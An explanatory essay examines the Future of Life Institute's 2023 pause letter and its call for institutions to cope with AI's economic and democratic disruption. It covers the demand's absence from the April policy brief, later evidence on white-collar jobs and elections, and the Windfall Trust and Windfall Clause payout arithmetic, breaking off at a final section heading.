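# The 2023 pause letter's call for institutions to cope with AI's economic and democratic disruption

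## What did the letter and the April 2023 brief ask for?

In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. FLI is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded it in 2014. Much of the debate over the letter concerned the pause, but FLI also listed seven governance measures in it. The last was a call for institutions to help societies cope with the economic and political disruption that AI would cause. Three weeks later, FLI published a policy paper for governments, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), referred to here as the April brief. It covers the other six measures but omits this one.

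### The letter and its signatories

OpenAI announced GPT-4, then its newest and strongest language model, on 14 March 2023 (Willison, 2023). The pause letter is dated 22 March, eight days later. FLI had wanted to keep it under embargo for longer, but someone shared it on social media, and it was in the news by 29 March.

FLI set the limit at systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Work on existing systems could continue. FLI did not define "more powerful" in the letter. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), posted on 31 March, it suggested a threshold on the amount of computation in a training run.

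According to the same FAQ, FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-governmental organisations. Other signatories, including Elon Musk, saw it only when FLI asked them to sign. Musk's foundation was a major donor to FLI, but Tegmark said Musk had no role in the drafting, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

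The number of signatures rose quickly. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) gave the first widely read figure in *Fortune* on 29 March. FLI's PDF of the letter from 5 May gives 27,565 signatures, and the letter's page now shows 31,810. Two students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), put the number above 50,000 that spring in *Why They're Worried*, perhaps because they counted names that FLI had not yet checked.

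None of these totals measures support for any particular line of the letter. Struckman and Kupiec, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to 143 people, nearly all of them early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told them he "disagreed with almost every line". Many of the people they spoke to worried about job losses, but that does not mean they wanted a new public institution. The economist Daron Acemoglu and Danielle Allen, who directed Harvard's centre for ethics, also signed, so the signatories included some people from the fields that the seventh measure concerns.

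### Seven demands, and the last of them

FLI wrote that AI developers must work with policymakers to speed up the building of "robust AI governance systems". These should include, at a minimum:

1. new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI;
2. oversight and tracking of highly capable AI systems and of large pools of computing power;
3. provenance and watermarking systems, which attach a record or hidden mark of origin, so that people can tell real media from synthetic and trace leaked models;
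4. auditing and certification;
5. legal liability for harm that AI causes;
6. public funding for technical research on AI safety;
7. institutions for coping with disruption.

FLI itself counted this way in its FAQ, where it mentioned tracking AI systems and computing power, then referred to "6 other governance responses".

In a single phrase, the seventh of its demands, FLI asked for "well-resourced institutions for coping with the dramatic economic and political disruptions ...". "Will cause" is the least qualified prediction in the letter. Elsewhere FLI wrote that AI systems "can pose" profound risks and that nonhuman minds "might eventually" outnumber us, and it framed the end of work as a choice by asking whether we should "automate away all the jobs". Taken literally, the seventh demand implies that the disruption will come even if the laboratories pause and the regulators do their work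 well, and that only how prepared people are remains open. That fits the letter's closing paragraph, where FLI hoped that an "AI summer" would "give society a chance to adapt".

FLI specifically mentions democracy here but not employment, which suggests that it worried more about the political disruption than the economic. It did not say how AI would damage democracy. Earlier in the letter, it had asked whether machines should fill information channels with "propaganda and untruth" and had objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", so forged news and private power are reasonable guesses. Of the twelve works cited in the footnotes as evidence of risk, one has a title about the labour market (*GPTs are GPTs*, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues) and none has a title that mentions democracy.

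The phrase also doesn't specify a body, task, budget or country. A labour ministry, an electoral commission, a United Nations agency and a charity could all qualify. FLI's request for research funding also gives no amount, but it does make clear what the money is for.

This vagueness caused confusion at once. In *Fortune*, Kahn took the demand for institutions as a request to governments, which is a fair reading, but he also combined it with the first item on the list. He therefore reported that the institutions for coping with disruption should include "new and capable regulatory authorities", which the letter lists as a separate demand.

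Some of the people behind the letter had written about AI's economic effects before. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, had drawn up the research agenda for an earlier open letter of 2015, and it begins with economics. They wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take over and in what order, and comparisons of retraining, apprenticeships, infrastructure projects, minimum wages, tax changes, the social safety net and a basic income. They also doubted that GDP per head would remain a useful guide in a heavily automated economy. The agenda listed questions for researchers and did not propose who should act on the answers. Still, it is a good deal more specific than what FLI wrote eight years later, when Tegmark was its president and Russell was one of the experts it consulted.

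### Coping institutions and AI regulators

An AI regulator sets and enforces rules for those who build or deploy AI. A coping institution deals with AI's effects on everyone else. It might count jobs lost to AI, replace part of workers' lost wages, or help an electoral authority respond to a forged recording the night before a vote.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) offer a theory of this difference. They trace harm from AI through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm occurs, and that harm leads to wider damage. "Capability-modifying" measures act on the first two steps by changing which AI systems exist or who can access them. Adaptation measures act on the later steps, reducing the expected damage without changing what AI can do or how far it has spread.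 Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and adjusting to the warming that happens anyway.

Bernardi and colleagues' example of a manipulated election shows how much room there is for adaptation. A government can make interference a crime to deter people from trying it. If some try anyway, public awareness campaigns and records of where photographs came from can keep voters from believing fakes. If voters do believe them, an impartial inquiry can establish what happened and, in extreme cases, the state can hold the election again. For job losses, Bernardi and colleagues mention compensation, which could in principle exceed the lost wages.

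The types of measure do not match neatly with types of institution. A ban on election interference counts as adaptation in this scheme, yet police and courts enforce it like any other rule. But the scheme is still useful for sorting FLI's seven demands. Regulators, compute tracking, audits and safety research all act mainly on AI systems and the firms that make them. Provenance falls in between, because Bernardi and colleagues count tags that a developer attaches to its output as a control on how AI spreads, and provenance records for media as a defence for elections. Liability is also mixed, because it compensates people, but only those who can trace a harm to a particular system. A clerk whose profession slowly stops hiring has nobody obvious to sue. Only the demand for institutions is entirely about adaptation.

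There is also an argument for building such institutions early. Bernardi and colleagues warn that a major disruption of the labour market could lead to mass dissatisfaction and instability, which would be harder to deal with than the first stages of automation. They cite work by Katya Klinova and the economist Anton Korinek.

In the FAQ, FLI wrote that its governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and that the pause could help direct political will towards them. It also acknowledged that AI was already harming workers and concentrating economic power. To show that it took present harms seriously, FLI listed initiatives it had supported, none of which is a programme for workers: a US risk-management framework, action by the US Federal Trade Commission on misleading claims about AI, two pieces of European legislation, and arms control for autonomous weapons.

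### What the April brief kept

FLI published the brief on 12 April 2023 and revised it a week later. The fourteen-page document made seven recommendations to policymakers, whether or not the laboratories paused. The letter also made seven, so it is easy to overlook that the brief omits the call for institutions to cope with AI's economic and democratic disruption.

| Demand in the pause letter | Recommendation in the April brief | What FLI added |
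|---|---|---|
| 1. Regulatory authorities dedicated to AI | 3. Capable national AI agencies | Korinek's blueprint; records of safety incidents |
| 2. Tracking of capable systems and computing power | 2. Regulated access to computing power | A risk assessment before large-scale access; identity checks on customers |
| 3. Provenance and watermarking | 5. Measures against model leaks, and 7. Standards for AI-generated content | Mandatory watermarks in models; disclosure of chatbots |
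| 4. Auditing and certification | 1. Mandatory third-party auditing and certification | Certification before deployment of high-risk systems |
| 5. Liability for AI-caused harm | 4. Liability for AI-caused harm | Strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems |
| 6. Public funding for technical safety research | 6. More funding for technical safety research | At least 25% of the resources of any national AI laboratory |
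| 7. Institutions for coping with disruption | None | Nothing |

The brief still has seven recommendations because FLI split the letter's provenance demand in two. The letter called for provenance systems to tell real content from synthetic and to track model leaks, and the brief makes a separate recommendation for each purpose.

The demands that carried over from the letter to the brief became much more detailed in the three weeks between them. The letter had mentioned liability in a four-word phrase. The brief proposed that developers of general-purpose AI be strictly liable, meaning that a victim need not prove negligence, and that a developer could share liability with the company that deployed its system. It also listed powers for the proposed agency. Nobody added similar detail to the demand for institutions, so a civil servant who wanted to act on it had no more guidance in April 2023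 than in March.

In the introduction to the brief, FLI still warned that more sophisticated systems "could destabilize labor markets and political institutions" and could concentrate enormous power in a few unelected corporations. "Could" is weaker than the letter's wording, that AI "will cause" the disruption. FLI did not return to the labour market after the introduction. The word "democracy", the one point of emphasis in the letter's seventh demand, does not appear in the brief.

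### The passages that come closest

The recommendation for national AI agencies looks most like an institutional answer. FLI took the design from Korinek's December 2021 Brookings article, *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*. Korinek started from leaked documents about Facebook, whose recommendation system maximised engagement at the expense of other things people value. He proposed a US federal "AI Control Council" that would fund research on how to control AI and decide which advanced systems to oversee. The council could require companies to assess their systems' effects. A social network, for example, might have to report on its users' mental health and on "democratic discourse". The council could also step in where it found risks and publish the lessons for consumers, workers and other developers.

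The council would be an AI regulator, and Korinek's precedents include the agencies that oversee aviation and nuclear power. It would touch on FLI's seventh demand in two ways. Its assessments could reveal harm to democracy, although FLI's summary replaced this example with the creation of new pathogens. Workers would also learn what problems to look out for, and perhaps which companies to avoid, but this information would not replace lost wages. Each impact assessment also starts from one system, while job losses across an economy result from the decisions of thousands of employers using many systems, so an agency could approve each system correctly and still miss the total. Korinek did want the council to handle effects that cut across existing agencies' fields, which could be read generously to include employment, but even then its tools would be rules for AI companies.

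The seventh recommendation is the nearest match on the political side. FLI wanted research and standards for content provenance that would let a reasonable person determine whether something online is synthetic or altered. It also wanted more "bot-or-not" laws, which require companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. California had had such a law since 2019, and FLI urged all governments to turn a similar principle in a UNESCO agreement into binding law. FLI presented the tools as a way to adapt, necessary "for society to absorb these new technologies", and Bernardi and colleagues class provenance as a defence against election manipulation. The brief therefore covers part of what a democracy might need, but it relies on standards, disclosure rules and each reader's judgement. It proposes no institution that would warn the public about a fake during a campaign or investigate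 a disputed result, and labels on media do not address the economic half of the demand.

FLI's recommendation on research funding is the oddest case in which it nearly called for a coping institution. FLI observed that the US National Science Foundation, which pays for much American academic research, had set up AI institutes in many disciplines, but that none was working specifically on the "large-scale, societal, or aggregate risks" of powerful AI. An institute for those risks could have been a first coping institution, at least for measuring what was happening. FLI instead asked for money for alignment (making systems act as people intend), robustness, and methods of explaining what a model does. These are all technical fields, so the recommendation would not have filled the gap FLI had identified in research on societal risks.

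FLI used the word "institutions" once more, in the conclusion, where it cited how governments had handled biological weapons, human genetic engineering and new medicines. These are also examples of controlling a technology.

### Why FLI left the demand out

FLI gave no reason for the omission. It called its recommendations "by no means exhaustive" and said that the project of AI governance would extend far beyond any pause, so the omission does not mean it had withdrawn the request. It also wrote that the recommendations "largely reflect a broader consensus among AI policy experts", but it did not link this to the omission.

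The remark about consensus is probably the best clue to why the brief did not recommend institutions for coping with AI's disruption. Most of its recommendations drew on something that already existed in April 2023, such as the draft EU AI Act for audits, American export licences for computing hardware, Korinek's article for the agency and California's law for chatbots. FLI cited no comparable draft for a coping institution. Unlike watermarks, the options that Russell and colleagues had listed, among them taxes, minimum wages and a basic income, also divide political parties. Lack of time is a weaker explanation, because FLI conceded that even the recommendations it did make might not be "fully achievable within a six month window", and they included a new national regulator, which would be slow to set up.

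FLI's own priorities may also help explain why the brief makes no recommendations for the seventh demand. FLI exists mainly to prevent extreme risks, and Reuters reported that critics that spring accused it of putting imagined catastrophes ahead of present harms. Unemployment offices and electoral commissions were outside its usual work. FLI's page for the letter still directs readers to the brief for policy recommendations.

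## Was the letter right that AI would disrupt the economy and democracy?

FLI's call for institutions that can cope with AI's disruption rests on two forecasts, one about work and one about democracy. Either could come true without the other, since AI could eliminate many office jobs without much effect on elections, or badly damage public debate without raising unemployment. Campaigners often link the two. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, quoted Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, on "a certain level of unemployment that could destabilize our country and our democracy". The claim that job losses would cause political damage needs its own evidence, separate from the evidence for either forecast.

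FLI did not say how large a "dramatic" disruption would be, or when it would come. Since it asked for new and well-resourced institutions, "dramatic" is most usefully read as too large for existing institutions to absorb. For work, the AI company Anthropic has provided one yardstick by outlining three levels of disruption to the US job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) took its headline figure from that exercise, with the losses coming within four years. For democracy, AI would have to change election results or break the means by which voters inform themselves and control the people in power, and its use in campaigns alone would not be enough.

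### What people disputed in 2023

Danielle Allen, a Harvard political philosopher who signed the letter, explained her reasons in an April 2023 *Washington Post* article, *The next level of AI is approaching. Our democracy isn't ready* (Allen, 2023). She argued that social media had made it "exceptionally easy for people with extreme views to connect and coordinate". She said that distance had once kept such people apart, and that American institutions had not yet found another way to restrain faction. She warned that generative AI would now help bad actors spread misinformation faster.

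Genetic Literacy Project's *This advance will increase productivity but also supercharge dislocation* (2023) reprints a forecast in which AI's threat to jobs has spread from truck drivers to lawyers, coders and anyone who lives off intellectual property. In a television interview that Harvard Kennedy School summarised, the forecaster also expected layoffs in the technology sector.

Her main worry, quoted in *The week in ideas* (2023), was that "we are simply ill-prepared". She wrote that a healthy democracy would "look ahead to probable economic transformation" and start planning for it. This concern is closer to the seventh demand than anything in the April brief. But the short-term steps she recommended were more third-party auditing, faster technical standards and regulation of computing power, none of which would help a displaced lawyer.

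The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed that misinformation and the effect on labour were among AI's main risks, but they thought FLI had misdescribed both. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they argued that propaganda is easy to write but hard to distribute. Open models good enough to write it had been available for some time, yet Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no prominent campaign that used them. They worried more about careless use, such as at the news site CNET, which had drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41.

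On jobs, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that high test scores do not mean AI will replace workers, since passing the bar exam does not show that a model can do a lawyer's work. They expected a subtler change, in which AI shifts power from workers to a few companies. Firms had already built image generators from artists' work without paying for it. They suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts, a small-scale way to cope with the disruption, but saw no political will for it.

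Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell disputed a different premise, that the damage from AI was inevitable. FLI had cited their paper on the costs and biases of large language models, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", and they replied on 31 March. They quoted the seventh demand and refused to accept that people must "adapt" to "a seemingly pre-determined technological future", in a passage reproduced in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They agreed that AI was already doing harm, including an explosion of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. According to the summary in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

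Employment figures cannot settle that objection, because it concerns who ought to change course. It also has more force against FLI's words "will cause" than against the call for institutions to cope with the disruption. If a company chooses to replace its clerks, the clerks need an income whether or not anyone could have stopped it.

Allen soon shifted her emphasis to two dangers, collapse and singularity, which she described with the economist Glen Weyl in *The Real Dangers of Generative AI* (Allen and Weyl, 2024). She later explained to Gultasli, in *Prof. Allen*, that collapse means deepfakes, misinformation and failing identity systems make the information behind democratic decisions unusable. The Journal of Democracy, which published the essay, summarises collapse more broadly as the loss of democratic control over key state functions. Singularity means that whoever holds the capital,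 the data and the means of surveillance gathers power that voters cannot check. Allen and Weyl traced it to the investment that the largest models require and the race to build them, and they had governments in mind as well as companies.

A prominent signatory and the letter's critics nearly agreed about power concentration, but they disagreed about whether a pause would do anything to address it.

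### Jobs since the letter

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about what AI could do is much less convincing now. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports that AI systems solved 4.4% of the coding problems on a standard test in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. It also cites a survey in which 46% of American adults used language models at work by mid-2025. Models have improved a great deal since, but how employers will respond is uncertain.

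In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a retraining non-profit that Raimondo co-founded, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if employment had kept to its 2005–19 path. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the total at about 31.9 million, compared with about 33.4 million on that path, a shortfall of 4.5%. The researchers think this is mostly because firms have hired less, not because they have dismissed people.

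The size of that gap depends on the trend line the researchers drew. If white-collar hiring would have slowed after 2019 anyway, the gap is smaller. The researchers also report a figure that doesn't depend on a trend line. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. But April 2023 came soon after a burst of pandemic hiring. AI is only a possible cause, and the researchers say that the end of that burst and higher interest rates may explain part of the gap.

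Job advertisements offer a better clue. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. High interest rates would not obviously lead firms to cut entry-level hiring in particular, but they could still produce this pattern if the industries that use AI most also over-hired during the pandemic, as much of the technology sector did.

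Brynjolfsson and his co-authors at Stanford can rule out more of the alternatives because they have monthly payroll records for individual workers, up to September 2025, from ADP, the largest American payroll-software company. They sorted occupations by exposure to AI and followed employment by age. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, employment fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The estimate controls for shocks to whole firms, so it would not attribute job cuts throughout a company to AI if they happened because loans became expensive. The result also holds when they exclude technology firms or jobs that people can do remotely. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than assists workers.

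This is the strongest evidence for the work forecast, though it concerns a narrow group. The 16% is a relative figure, a gap between groups, so part of it could come from growth in less exposed jobs. All4Ed (2026), an education non-profit, summarises a study by Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, who found that young graduates' chances of finding a job had been declining for decades, since before ChatGPT. That long decline cannot easily explain a sudden difference between exposed and unexposed occupations, but it does mean that AI does not account for all unemployment among young graduates.

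*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, July 2026) found no such effect on employment, but it found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in occupations heavily exposed to AI. Edlich and Slok, both at the investment firm Apollo, put the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measured exposure by how people actually used Anthropic's Claude, whereas most earlier researchers had relied on guesses about which tasks AI could do. Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in heavily exposed occupations after 2023 and subtracts the change in the others. The difference should be the effect of AI, provided that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

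The two studies can both be right about employment. If firms keep their experienced staff and hire fewer beginners, total employment in an occupation barely changes while the number of 22-year-olds drops. A study of 321 occupations could also miss a modest fall. The studies conflict on pay, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers adjusted mainly by changing headcount, not wages. In Edlich and Slok's wage results, service workers had the largest decline, 24.3%, and top earners had no significant decline, which isn't the pattern that Allen and others worried about lawyers and coders had predicted. Low-paid workers won unusually large pay rises in the tight labour market after the pandemic, and a return to normal could produce much the same result in the data.

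When asked directly, few workers say they have lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned from YouGov in the summer of 2026. About 3%, fewer than forty people, said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had gained a promotion or other advancement because of it. More importantly, the survey misses the group in which the payroll study found the damage, because people who were never hired have no lost job to report.

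### How unemployment stayed low

In June 2026 the Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued against people who say that AI will eliminate all human jobs. It noted that three years after the letter, US unemployment was still only 4.3% and the last three job reports showed significant growth. The unemployment figure is good evidence against that forecast, but FLI predicted disruption in the letter, which is a weaker claim and can happen even when unemployment is 4.3%.

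The unemployment rate is the number of people who are out of work and looking for it, divided by everyone who is working or looking. It does not count jobs that firms never create. A graduate who would have taken such a job may find other work, go back to university or stop searching, and none of these raises the number of unemployed people. Since April 2023 the rest of the economy has added about six jobs for every white-collar job lost, so other work was available.

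Even if each of the 1.5 million missing jobs had left one more person unemployed, the US unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.9 percentage points, because the labour force is roughly 170 million people. A rate of 4.3% would have been 3.4% with those jobs, and few people would notice that difference unless they were looking for it.

The national average also hides variation between groups. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *The Changing College-to-Work Transition and The Rise of Precarious Graduates*, unemployment among recent graduates has passed 5% and, for the first time in more than thirty years, exceeds the rate for the whole workforce. About 40% of graduates work in jobs that don't require a degree, but that share has been high for decades, so it is poor evidence about AI.

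So far the disruption of work looks real but not dramatic. A shortfall of 4.5%, even if AI caused all of it, is less than a quarter of the one-in-five loss in Jassem's headline. Starting a white-collar career has become harder, and AI is probably one reason. But FLI set no date, and the main payroll and wage data end in 2025, so the forecast could still prove right.

### Elections and power

The elections of 2024 were the first large test of the letter's forecast about democracy. Experts predicted at the start of that year that AI-driven disinformation would soon be the greatest threat to global stability, according to *Os reais perigos da IA para a democracia* (Woolley, 2026), the Portuguese version of an essay Woolley wrote with Dean Jackson. During the campaigns, chatbots imitated politicians, campaigns used AI-generated cartoon avatars to soften a candidate's image, and people used AI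 to make fake intimate pictures of women running for office.

These cases show that people used AI, in some cases seriously harming the women concerned, but not that AI changed an election result. A researcher would need to know how people would have voted without the fake, and an election has no control group. A candidate who loses after a deepfake circulates may have been losing already, so close timing is weak evidence.

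Experiments on persuasion do have a control group, but they measure changes in participants' opinions rather than election results. Researchers typically pay some people to talk to a chatbot about a candidate or policy, give others an unrelated task, and compare the two groups' opinions afterwards. Suppose the conversation moves support by 5 percentage points. If 2% of voters have such a conversation in a real campaign, and half of the effect lasts until polling day, the result moves by 0.05 points, or one voter in 2,000. These figures are invented, but any forecast of electoral damage has to make an assumption about each step. The effect could also be smaller in a real campaign, where voters have less reason than paid participants to keep talking to the chatbot and rival campaigns can use the same tools.

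A small effect can still matter in a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million, a far smaller margin than one in 2,000. But whether persuasion on this scale ever decided an election would depend largely on chance, and an election authority could hardly detect the effect.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the hard part of misinformation is distributing it therefore holds up fairly well for campaigns and foreign governments, which have to find an audience. It holds up less well for a company whose chatbot people already consult about other things, because that company already has an audience. In that case, the risk of misinformation is also a risk of concentrated power.

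*AI's Real Dangers For Democracy* (Jackson and Woolley, 2025) also turned from the 2024 campaigns to slower dangers. It predicted that AI would displace ordinary political communication, that wealth and power would concentrate until only the facade of democracy remained, and that trustworthy sources of information would weaken further. But Allen told Gultasli that private power on this scale "has already emerged", and compared the technology companies with the East India Company and the monopolies of the Gilded Age. Ash Center's *A Time for Choosing* reports that she similarly sees DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, as the work of an ideology that gives technology and its wealthiest leaders an extreme role in the world.

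It is harder to say how much of this disruption AI has caused. Allen's most vivid example is Elon Musk's share of the world's satellites, which comes more from rockets than from language models. An elected president decided to create DOGE. She also thinks Europe has regulated technology companies better than the United States has, and calls the American failure political and not permanent. If Allen is right, the outcome depends on governments at least as much as on AI, and the letter's phrase "will cause" was too strong.

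Some people who do not fear AI share this worry. The Internet Governance Project, in the same piece that dismissed the job forecasts, objected to growing ties between AI companies and US security agencies. An executive order that month had set up voluntary arrangements for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. The group feared that AI would become a military technology and that claims of national security would strengthen the state at the expense of individual rights. Allen and Weyl had similarly warned of unaccountable public power.

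### Building before the evidence is settled

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their views somewhat since 2023. In November 2026, they and the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani announced a research non-profit called STABL. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They still disagree with supporters of a pause about speed, because they expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of AI's effects more than the technology will. They also criticise opponents of the industry who rely mainly on slowing AI down, arguing that these opponents share AI executives' assumption that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

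Even so, they want much of what the seventh demand asked for. They think existing institutions provide stability but need "serious reforms", and they say resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks and must become central. They also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. A reader can therefore reject both FLI's forecast of speed and the pause, and still want institutions that can cope with AI's disruption.

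Their premise is also a reason to start early, although they do not put it this way. If organisations are slow to adopt AI, workers will be protected for a while, but governments will probably also be slow to build the agencies or reform the benefits needed to protect them later.

The main risk in starting early is preparing for the wrong harm. If employers stop hiring beginners, as the payroll data suggest, unemployment insurance will miss many of those affected, because it generally requires a previous job. If employers squeeze wages instead, as Edlich and Slok found, the people affected still have jobs and need a different kind of help. Economists who accept the danger disagree about the remedy. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants governments to create jobs in care, education and public services before they turn to cash payments.

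This uncertainty is a reason to start with cheap, reversible measures. Better statistics on hiring would be useful under every forecast here and would help show which remedy fits. A permanent national income fund would commit much more to one forecast being right. STABL's plans, which include studying the disruption of labour markets, are among the cheap measures.

But waiting for better statistics also carries risks. Research on "scarring" cited by the Russell Sage Foundation finds that a bad start to a career can lower a person's earnings and slow their progress for years. A graduate who couldn't find work in 2025 faces that harm even if economists later decide that interest rates were to blame.

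## What did FLI later do to give the demand content?

FLI added nothing to the call for institutions when the letter's six months ran out. In FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), published on 21 September, Anthony Aguirre, then its executive director, said that the letter had "proposed policies" as well as giving a warning. The policies FLI listed were a register of large stocks of computing power, audits of powerful systems, and licences for developers who could prove their systems were safe. Neither this list nor the April brief included the institutions. Of the eight signatories whose comments FLI also printed, only Danielle Allen mentioned economic change.

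Aguirre (2024) repeated the demand on the letter's first anniversary, writing in *The Pause Letter* that "we need" public funding for safety research and "well-resourced institutions to cope with incoming disruptions". This version is shorter than the original and omits the words "economic and political" and the emphasis on democracy. Aguirre also warned that automation could condemn "millions to economic disempowerment", but did not specify an institution, task or budget.

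FLI did more about the demand through its projects, grants and lobbying than through these statements. Some of that work was research into what an institution might look like, and some was advocacy aimed at governments or the public. A good design for an income fund may be valuable, but paying a translator who has lost her job would also take an operating institution with staff, money and a continuing duty to the people AI affects.

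### The Windfall Trust

FLI's most ambitious project of this kind was the Windfall Trust, a plan for a fund that would pay an income to people worldwide. Anna Yelizarova led the work, according to her FLI staff page, *Anna Yelizarova*.

FLI explained the problem in *The Windfall Trust*. Many AI companies want to build systems that do all economically valuable work better than people can. If they succeed, FLI expects widespread joblessness and few new jobs, so retraining and temporary benefits would probably not be enough. The job losses would also cross borders, and governments without a strong tax base or welfare system would struggle to respond.

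Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, describes how poor countries could lose out even if they use little AI. Companies have moved factories abroad because wages there are low. If machines become cheaper than even the lowest-paid workers, companies may bring production home, and poorer countries would lose the export jobs that much of their growth has depended on. She cites an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, of which only $1.7 trillion would reach the Global South outside China.

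The fund would belong to all of humanity, and everyone would have a share from birth. Payments would start with the poorest people and spread as the fund grew, until there was an income floor for everyone. Starting with the poorest is practical because a small fund can help them long before it can pay everyone. Yelizarova doesn't regard the payments as charity, because companies built modern AI on public data and knowledge that people accumulated over centuries.

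This is a much larger disruption than anything in the employment data so far, and Yelizarova says that her scenario is not a forecast. Some employers do seem to have stopped hiring beginners, but the fund would be a poor remedy for that problem.

### What the Windfall Clause would pay

The money was to come from the Windfall Clause, which predates the pause letter. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. FLI and OpenAI helped fund the research, and an appendix sketches three ways to distribute the money, one of them called the "Windfall Trust". FLI had therefore already helped pay for one possible answer to the economic half of the demand when it left the institutions out of the April brief. It may have omitted the clause because the brief was for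 governments and the clause is a promise by companies.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing would have a low expected cost, because a company would probably never have to pay much, and that signing would earn goodwill from employees, customers and governments. They also rely on this low cost to argue that American company law allows directors to sign. But the expected cost rises as a windfall becomes more likely, so companies have the most reason to sign when they are least likely to have to pay.

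The report includes an illustrative schedule that works like income tax brackets, based on a company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of world output. The company owes nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profit between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profit between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profit above 10%.

Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year and 8.3 billion people share the money, roughly today's figures. A company whose profit equals 1% of world output makes $1.2 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion and pays 1% of the remaining $1.08 trillion, which comes to $10.8 billion, or about $1.30 for each person in the world. The table applies the same steps to larger profits.

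| One company's yearly profit | Amount owed | Share of its profit | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of world output ($1.2 trillion) | $10.8 billion | 0.9% | $1.30 |
| 2% of world output ($2.4 trillion) | $251 billion | 10% | $30 |
| 10% of world output ($12 trillion) | $2.2 trillion | 18% | $262 |
| 20% of world output ($24 trillion) | $8.2 trillion | 34% | $984 |

The payment at the 1% threshold is tiny because the 20% rate applies only to profit above that threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues included the small early payments to get companies used to paying and to give a court evidence that the companies had meant to be bound. Paying only the poorest tenth of the world would raise the amount to about $13 each. If the trust invested the money and paid out only the returns, as many public wealth funds do, the $13 would fall to well under a dollar in the first year.

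Yelizarova points to two existing funds that pay far more. Alaska's Permanent Fund typically pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year from oil revenue, but residents do not formally own a share and the state can cut the payments. The fund of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, which she calls "a powerful model", pays $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects the payments. A single company would need profits equal to about a fifth of world output to give everyone in the world even $1,000 under the clause.

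The profit would have to go to a single company because the schedule applies to each company separately. Ten companies that each made profits equal to 1% of world output would together owe $108 billion, about a twentieth of what one company with the same total profit would owe. The clause is therefore a remedy for extreme concentration of wealth in one firm. It would raise little if AI made a whole industry very rich, or if the gains went to thousands of firms that had replaced their staff.

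O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits had passed the threshold of 1% of world output. When the Future of Life Institute described the trust, it noted that even the world's most profitable company was several hundred billion dollars short of that threshold. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, made profits equal to about 0.06% of world output that year, which would have put it in the bracket that pays nothing. Of the companies that existed when the report came out, only the state oil company Saudi Aramco made enough to reach the next bracket, where the rate is 1%.

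### Objections from inside the trust

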